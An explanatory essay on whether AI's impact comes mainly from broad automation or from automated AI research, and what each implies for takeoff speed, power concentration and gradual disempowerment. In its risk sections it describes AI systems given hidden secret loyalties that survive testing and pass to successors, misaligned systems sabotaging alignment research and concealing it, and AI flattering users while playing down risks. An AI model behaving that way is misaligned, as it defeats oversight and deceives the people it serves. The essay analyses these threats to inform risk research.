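# What broad automation and research-led AI progress each imply for takeoff speed and AI risk

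## Two accounts of where AI's economic value will come from

People who expect AI to transform the world disagree about how it will do so. On the broad-automation path, AI changes the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, from bookkeeping to retail to construction. On the research-led path, its main effects come from automating research, above all research on AI itself. The disagreement matters in practice because people who worry about AI have limited time and money and must decide whether to prepare for a sudden jump in capability inside a laboratory or for a long, visible change across society.

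Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years. Writers differ on when the period starts. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses more on the time before human-level AI, when systems still fall short of people but already have a huge impact. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that AI systems cause by improving AI. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow.

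### What the heads of the AI companies have said

One can expect research-led progress without expecting Good's explosion. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the fullest statement of the hopeful version. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. His argument rests on major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which he estimates arrive about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This suggests to Amodei that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and that AI could raise the rate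 of discovery tenfold. Cell cultures and animal experiments still take time, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year. For much the same reason, he also expects AI that improves AI to matter less than readers might imagine.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been just as hopeful about science. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he spoke of curing perhaps all diseases and finding new energy sources. He used energy to explain his phrase "radical abundance". If AI helps to solve fusion, batteries or superconductors, he said, energy will cost almost nothing, and as a result so will desalinated water. He was still predicting a "golden era of discovery" when he spoke to Fortune (2026).

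The view of OpenAI's Sam Altman falls between the two accounts. In *Three Observations* (2025), he compared AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every corner of the economy, and asked readers to imagine up to a million junior AI co-workers, with similar agents in every field of knowledge work. He added that the effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else". A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he moved closer to the research-led account, writing that its use to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI.

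Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI and later of the company Mechanize, read the earlier statements as a shared claim that AI will create economic value mainly through research. They tried to refute that claim in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their reading is somewhat unfair. Their summary changed Altman's "may" to "likely". Amodei wrote that the full list of applications is extremely long and includes robotics and manufacturing, and that he had picked the areas with the most potential to improve human life directly. He also expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that the present economic arrangement stops making sense, which is broad automation. All three were describing AI's benefits rather than dividing its value between research and other work, and a cure for cancer is worth far more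 to people than it adds to GDP.

### The growth accounting

Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology able to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, even if it did nothing else. But they claim the same technology would create more value outside research.

To support it, they ask how much research has contributed so far to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics splits this growth into three parts. The first two are capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings for each hour of work, and change in the composition of the workforce. The rest is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever lets the same workers and machines produce more.

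US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and TFP by about 0.8%. For privately funded research, Erdil and Barnett use the Bureau's figure of 0.2 percentage points a year. For public research, they use *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which tracked productivity after large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies and attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to government-funded research. A quarter of 0.8 is another 0.2 points. Research therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%.

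| Source of US labour productivity growth | Points per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about 50% |
| Private research | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Other TFP growth (better management, learning by doing, spread of knowledge) | about 0.4 | about 20% |
| Remainder, including workforce composition | about 0.15 | under 10% |

The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research. Erdil and Barnett take this ratio as support for their estimate that capital deepening contributes about five times as much as private research, on the assumption that both kinds of spending have equally steep diminishing returns.

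The 0.2 points for private research are an undercount, though, because they include only spillovers, the benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* states that a full account must add the direct returns to the investing firm. A separate official series, FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, attributes 0.3 points of labour productivity growth to research intensity in both 2023 and 2024, after 0.1 in 2022 and nothing in 2021. If the direct part had averaged 0.2 or 0.3 points over the whole period, research would explain about a third of the growth instead of a fifth. The spending match is also less impressive, because firms decide how much to spend based on the returns they keep, which the 0.2 leaves out.

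Research can be valuable even when its budget is small. In a December 2025 revision, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered the share of TFP growth they attribute to public research from a quarter to a fifth, which barely changes the total. But they also estimated the yearly return on non-defence public research at 140 to 210%, and concluded that the government spends far too little on it. Erdil and Barnett accept that such underinvestment is possible in principle, but doubt that it could make research account for most TFP growth, given how many other things make productivity differ between places and periods.

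Erdil and Barnett's positive case for broad automation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. For labour in the US economy it is about 0.6, so one percent more labour gives about 0.6% more output. They think this is probably around five times the elasticity for research, which puts research near 0.12. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They advise anyone who wants to produce the most economic value to automate whatever the economy pays the most for. The larger economy can then reinvest its output, and they think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more.

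They also give an estimate less favourable to their view. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) models an economy in which the growth rate of productivity equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β, a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It estimates β at 3.4 for the US economy from 1930 to 2015, so 1% more research effort eventually yields about 0.3% (1/3.4) more output. That makes research about as important as capital and half as important as labour. The figure is generous to research because it assumes that research drives all growth in total factor productivity.

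The elasticities favour broad automation, but research is a small sector, so a given amount of AI labour enlarges it by a large percentage. Suppose AI could supply extra work worth 1% of the national wage bill. This would raise output by about 0.6% if it were spread over all jobs. If it all went into research, it would enlarge research labour by 20% and, at an elasticity of 0.12, eventually raise output by about 2%. This somewhat overstates the advantage of research, because laboratories also need equipment. Broad automation adds more when AI labour is abundant. If the elasticities hold over so large a range, ten times as much labour everywhere would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much research would add about a third, or double output on the Bloom figure. The accounting therefore fits a world of plentiful AI workers much better than one in which the first capable systems are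 few and expensive.

Erdil and Barnett argue that firms will mostly use their AI systems for work other than research, because most of the gain from research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. That seems right for most industries. The argument is weaker for an AI company that automates its own research, since the company can sell a better model.

### Which jobs AI could take over first

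The accounting concerns only value, so Erdil and Barnett make a separate argument, based on skills, about the order in which AI will automate jobs. They think most research jobs need far more than abstract reasoning. The AI models of early 2025 were already good at abstract reasoning, but in their view that isn't enough to expect AI to automate science before everything else. For example, a US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists in order of importance. By their own labelling, only 6 of the 14 need abstract reasoning alone, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, and only one of those 6 is in the top five. The most important task is following safety procedures with toxic materials, and others involve preparing tissue samples or running electron microscopes. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found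 the same pattern.

An AI that could do all of this would need to handle equipment, work with colleagues and manage long projects. By the time such a system exists, they argue, AI will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs. They therefore expect several years or even decades of disruptive automation, highly visible to the public, before AI fully automates research.

This judgement dates from early 2025 and rests on the two men's guesses about which tasks count as reasoning. It also concerns full automation, but AI can change a research field without fully automating it. Amodei had already described a virtual biologist that could direct lab robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students, without needing to do physical lab work itself.

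The choice of occupation matters even more. AI researchers work at computers, and their job includes no toxic materials. It still demands long planning and good judgement about which experiments to run, but there are several reasons why AI might take it over early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first capable AI workers are costly to run, companies will use them where they replace the most expensive people.
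- Trial and error is cheap. A research programme can survive many bad ideas if it produces one very good one, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time.
- Regulation is light. In many other fields the law requires, or will probably come to require, a human for particular tasks.
- The AI companies know this work better than any other, and they own the training data for it, including years of their own code.

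The companies' stated priorities fit this list. When Perrigo asked how far away an automated AI researcher was, Hassabis guessed a few years. He said that his company was pushing hard on coding assistants and that Anthropic focused mostly on them. These priorities are weak evidence that automating AI research is feasible, and Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI research could accelerate itself for long without more computing power for experiments. Measurements of AI research speed from 2026 bear on that dispute more directly than any list of job tasks. But the skills argument, though strong for medicine, is much weaker for AI research, the one field on which an intelligence explosion depends.

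### Value, speed and strategic importance

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that ordinary work accounts for most of the value AI adds to the economy at every stage, very little follows about takeoff speed. Their own scenario, which they call a "general automation explosion", involves tenfold growth, which is fast. Research's modest share of past growth also doesn't limit how quickly one field can advance. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find relative to the progress made, is 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for computer chips. An average over all industries is therefore a poor guide to what extra research would do in AI.

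Strategic importance can also differ from economic value. A state that automated research on AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons might gain more power over its rivals than one that automated all its shops and offices, even if the other's GDP grew faster. Competition between states would then push governments to automate that research first.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a related argument about timing in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Some forecasters call a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before or after growth picks up. He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which would be too expensive to replace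 many workers but might still be clever enough to neutralise everyone who opposes it. He also points out that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while growth in world output only sped up substantially around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that one historical case is weak evidence, but it shows that control of the world can change hands while economic growth still looks ordinary.

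## Judging how fast each path would go

How fast a path goes depends more on how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself than on how much value the path creates. That feedback works differently in software, chip design and chip factories.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops, one for each type of explosion. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms and training data, which yields better AI without more chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the raw materials and building the factories.

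Every loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. Factories have to adopt a new chip design before they can produce it, and printing as many new chips as already exist might take a year. Building new factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because chip production needs advanced robots.

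Short delays alone don't produce an explosion. Once AI does the research, better AI amounts to more research input. If doubling that input more than doubles the output, each doubling takes less time than the one before and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the output, progress jumps when AI takes over and then slows down again.

| Loops in operation | Longest delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
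|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months | about 50% | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | many months | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full stack (all three) | years | about 90% | 10^23 |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The odds of acceleration ignore human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the real odds are lower. They also rest on very different kinds of evidence. For software, the best guess is that doubling the research input yields 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds are about even. For chips, each past doubling of research input has yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The 90% for the full stack comes mostly from the simple argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate.

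The full-stack loop is the closest of these to broad automation, since it requires AI to do construction, mining and factory work. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress without more factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until effective compute doubles within months or less. The broad path can therefore begin slowly and still end very fast, so slow progress in the first decade would be poor evidence that progress will stay slow in the second.

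They also describe a bumpy scenario, in which a software explosion stalls after a thousandfold gain in effective compute. By their rule of thumb, that gain equals one jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Slower growth driven by chips and factories follows later.

### How much progress software alone could compress

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates the software loop in more detail. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Computing power stays fixed throughout.

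The result depends mainly on three guesses:

- Software progress speeds up at once by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- Progress then accelerates further with a probability of about 60%.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

From these they estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

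The initial speed-up matters more here than the word "explosion" suggests. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress equal six years of software progress. At eight times the old pace, that much software progress takes nine months, even if the pace never rises again. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on whether a large number of AI researchers could speed up software research eightfold without more chips.

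### The computing bottleneck

Erdil and Barnett doubt that adding researchers alone could greatly speed up AI progress. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips would soon have a long queue of experiments.

The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1. If researchers and computing power start with equal shares in research and σ is below 1, the standard formula implies that unlimited researchers with fixed computing power would multiply research output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.7, that is 2^(7/3), or about five. The same six years of software progress would then take at least 14 months, just too long to meet Davidson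 and Houlden's mark.

Small changes in the elasticity make an enormous difference:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 900 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |

Nobody knows which row is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. One unsolved problem is whether experiments must grow along with the models that companies train. If they must, a fixed stock of chips becomes a tighter constraint every year.

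Some weaker evidence suggests that the bottleneck is looser than 0.7 implies. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI researchers guessed that cutting their computing power to a tenth would slow their progress by 40%. In the example above, the same cut would slow it by about three quarters. But the researchers were guessing about having less computing power, and their guesses may not hold for a laboratory with hundreds of times more researchers.

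### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity by asking how much each gain in capability helps research in practice. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up although human labour and computing power from outside the loop stay fixed. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.) Their condition is:

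return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put its response to algorithms at about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

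Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises productivity by 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the period in question. A 9% gain per point, compounded 16 times, gives a factor of four. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

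But the 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold in one estimate that the authors list. That would double the return and lower the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.

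The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging how fast each path would go. Two of the authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In a research note for METR, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Passing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion either. AI may help with only some parts of model training, and the other parts would then make up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code already uses half of the chips' capacity, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again.

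### Why a fast takeoff need not show up in GDP

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful throughout the economy. The software loop requires only the narrow ones. An AI could become superb at optimising training code and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check while remaining mediocre at running a hospital ward. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on GDP.

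This is another reason Erdil and Barnett's growth accounting doesn't imply a slow takeoff, since the value of broad automation might come after the acceleration or result from it. Nor does a fast takeoff in AI research imply fast automation of the wider economy. Better algorithms might do less and less for broad capabilities, for instance because good data on messy work is scarce, so a fast takeoff in AI research could leave much of the economy unautomated at first.

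Money connects the two paths. When AI does more useful work, its makers earn more and can buy more chips, which yield better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run on one company's revenue, long before it shows in national statistics. On their figures, the loop could sustain acceleration by itself if each point on the capabilities index raised spending on training by about 15%. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers.

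The money loop is slower than the software loop because chips and power plants take time to build. Investors still supply much of the money, so spending can fall if their expectations do. Local opposition also slows construction, and it stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Widespread AI adoption pays for the computing power that a research-led takeoff might need, so slow adoption would also slow research if computing power is the bottleneck.

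### What the measurements of 2026 show

The most quoted number, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is also one of the weakest. The paper reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, examining what the figure implies for research, argues that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work limits output less than this assumes or that much of the extra code is worth little.

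METR's own staff examined progress more directly for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

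METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's figure of 1.9 implies that AI now adds about 70% to the earlier pace. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This favours the research-led account because it suggests that the extra speed did not come simply from spending revenue on bigger training runs, though money may still have paid for more experiments and more AI assistants. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

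Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which Cunningham and colleagues lack. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, so they measure something close to narrow capabilities. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

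Anthropic's speed-up may instead be a one-off gain from training models to reason at length. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up a year earlier, in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. AI coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. This explanation would fit the lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, so its estimate deserves more weight than the public scores alone would justify.

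Data from OpenAI offer a partial test, because they cover pretraining, the stage before reasoning training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the company's record of this loss, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of that record for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

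Late reasoning training can't easily explain that, but a backlog can. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the steep fall will end when the backlog runs out. The trend over the next few models should settle this better than any further analysis of the existing 13.

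Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Swedish site Techkoll reports the opposite mismatch in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), where OpenAI's loss has now broken its trend but two capability indexes have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

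Broad automation is much harder to find in the data so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains, and their answers are weak evidence of what more capable systems would do. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that broad automation has driven AI's recent acceleration, except through the revenue it brings AI companies. We can't conclude from the survey that the broad path will stay slow, because Forethought's gradual scenario would look much the same in its first years.

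## Working out which dangers each path brings

Fast progress is dangerous in itself because finding and fixing faults takes time. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they may notice this only after months of use. Suppose researchers need six months to discover such a fault and trace its cause. If AI makes three years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not, the newest systems will by then be ahead of the one under study by eighteen months of progress at the old pace. The faulty system may also have done much of the work of developing its successors.

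AI can speed up safety research too. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, Tom Davidson imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment and thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If the first systems are well enough aligned, each generation could make the next one safer, but badly aligned systems might sabotage the work and hide it. In a fast explosion, safety therefore depends heavily on how well aligned the first systems to take over the research are, at a time when people have had little chance to study them.

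Political institutions are slower still. Rose Hadshar of Forethought told Zershaaneh Qureshi in March 2026 that checks on power developed over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to vast AI workforces. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. If AI progressed at three times its usual pace, about ten years' worth of progress would happen in that time.

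### Who controls an intelligence explosion

Fast progress also enlarges small leads. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both then speed up tenfold. The rival is still three months behind, but that gap now equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

How widely power is spread depends on whether the explosion needs new chips. A software explosion doesn't, so Davidson and colleagues expect whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms to control it. That probably means the US, and if the explosion is large enough, a single company could pull far ahead. If progress also requires better chips, the firms that design and make them gain indirect influence, and so do Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

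A full-stack explosion also needs mines, construction and power plants. Davidson and colleagues expect it to spread power most widely, with a large role for China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly. Authoritarian states may have an advantage, because they can keep regulation light and savings high.

This comparison covers companies and countries but leaves out citizens. A full-stack explosion relies on robots, so a country could become very powerful while its workers lost all their bargaining power.

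### Seizing power without other people's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could turn control of AI into control of a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Once AI can do their work, the group no longer has to persuade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

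- A head of state or a general replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty, which survives testing and stays hidden when the army or the government starts to use them. Systems that design their successors could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

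David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described the change in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can ring soldiers they know to check. Duvenaud said that nobody outside a small group can tell who is in charge if the army is made up of robots and only that group holds the administrator rights.

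A software explosion mainly increases the danger from exclusive access, since it widens the gap between the leading company and everyone else. But the company would still have no army, so to stage a coup its leaders would have to break into military systems, win over a head of state, or wait until the armed forces had adopted their AI. Coups are also a danger on the broad path, because building an army of obedient machines requires automation far outside the laboratory.

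### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The best-known account of the danger on the broad path is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states, without a coup, as AI replaces human participation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that these systems serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but Kulveit and colleagues believe it is a large part of what keeps the systems serving people.

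About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them earn it by doing useful work. If AI does that work instead, they lose that income.

Firms would also hand over decisions, because competitors that supervised their AI less closely would be faster and cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. Regulation also encourages automation, since employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. If people think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to train for it, and a shortage of trained people makes automation more attractive.

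Culture is a less familiar case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can write, select and repeat ideas whether or not those ideas are good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

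Finally, states need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It could also use AI to suppress protests when human soldiers might refuse to.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy state to repair a damaged economy, or the other way round, can backfire. If wages collapse, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can likewise use their wealth to shape both laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. All of this can happen without AI systems plotting against anyone, if each company, ministry or customer simply takes the next step that looks useful.

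### What happens to people's share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic and political influence shrinks, though they may stay rich or grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages are still 60, but workers' share of income has fallen to a third of what it was. Growth figures would show a boom but not this relative disempowerment. If labour's share fell to 5%, total wages would drop to 15, a quarter of their old level. Even if total wages stayed at 60, workers could be worse off if competition from AI-run businesses made housing and food much more expensive.

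Labour's share need not fall that far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a growth model to compare several scenarios. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, workers move into the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Inequality rises at first but eventually declines towards its old level. If AI can do everything, human input becomes irrelevant in the long run, and a growing share of a fast-growing economy goes to AI.

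That last result follows only if AI systems keep what they earn. In the example above, the people who own capital see their income rise sixfold, from 40 to 240.

### Whether owners would stay in control

Davidson bases his main objection on this point. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and aligned AI advisers can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could run so many copies that competition would push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. Rich people would still decide which films, news and ideas were worth paying for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and would be few enough to agree on a response.

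Davidson therefore expects the process to concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. He can imagine all humans losing power even if developers solve alignment, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a gradual danger is less urgent, because people will understand it better once it begins.

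Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, answered the point about ownership in his interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He said something similar was already happening with AI, since ordinary savers could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI at the time. Owners can even lose their property legally. If the machine economy makes a family's land very valuable, a property tax could force the family to sell.

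He calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but doubts it would be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only restricted versions, because few would tolerate AI that is excellent at organising protests against them.

Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive story of how people would lose even a small permanent income. His other historical comparison, with English kings who became figureheads, is weaker than the one with the aristocracy. Parliament had one king beheaded and replaced another, so the monarchy did not simply lose its power through gradual drift.

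Much of this dispute concerns the few people at the top. Davidson agrees that ordinary competition could disempower most of the population even if no one tries to seize power. For people with little capital, it matters less whether a few humans still make the decisions that affect them or no humans do.

Davidson also describes a version of total disempowerment that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. The AI doesn't seek power, but it isn't fully truthful. People who insist on honest systems automate less, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years while companies have enormous amounts of AI labour available to fix the problem, and Davidson doubts that such partial misalignment would last.

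### Resistance and permanence

Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps cushioning job losses better than the US, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

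Jedlička's examples support his claim that resistance is likely, but they are weaker evidence that it would succeed. He notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make revolts easier to predict and suppress, so the timing of resistance matters. A strike hurts an employer who still needs the strikers, but it has little force once AI can replace them. If people resist early, though, the broad path may be much less gradual than its name suggests. Jedlička even expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives.

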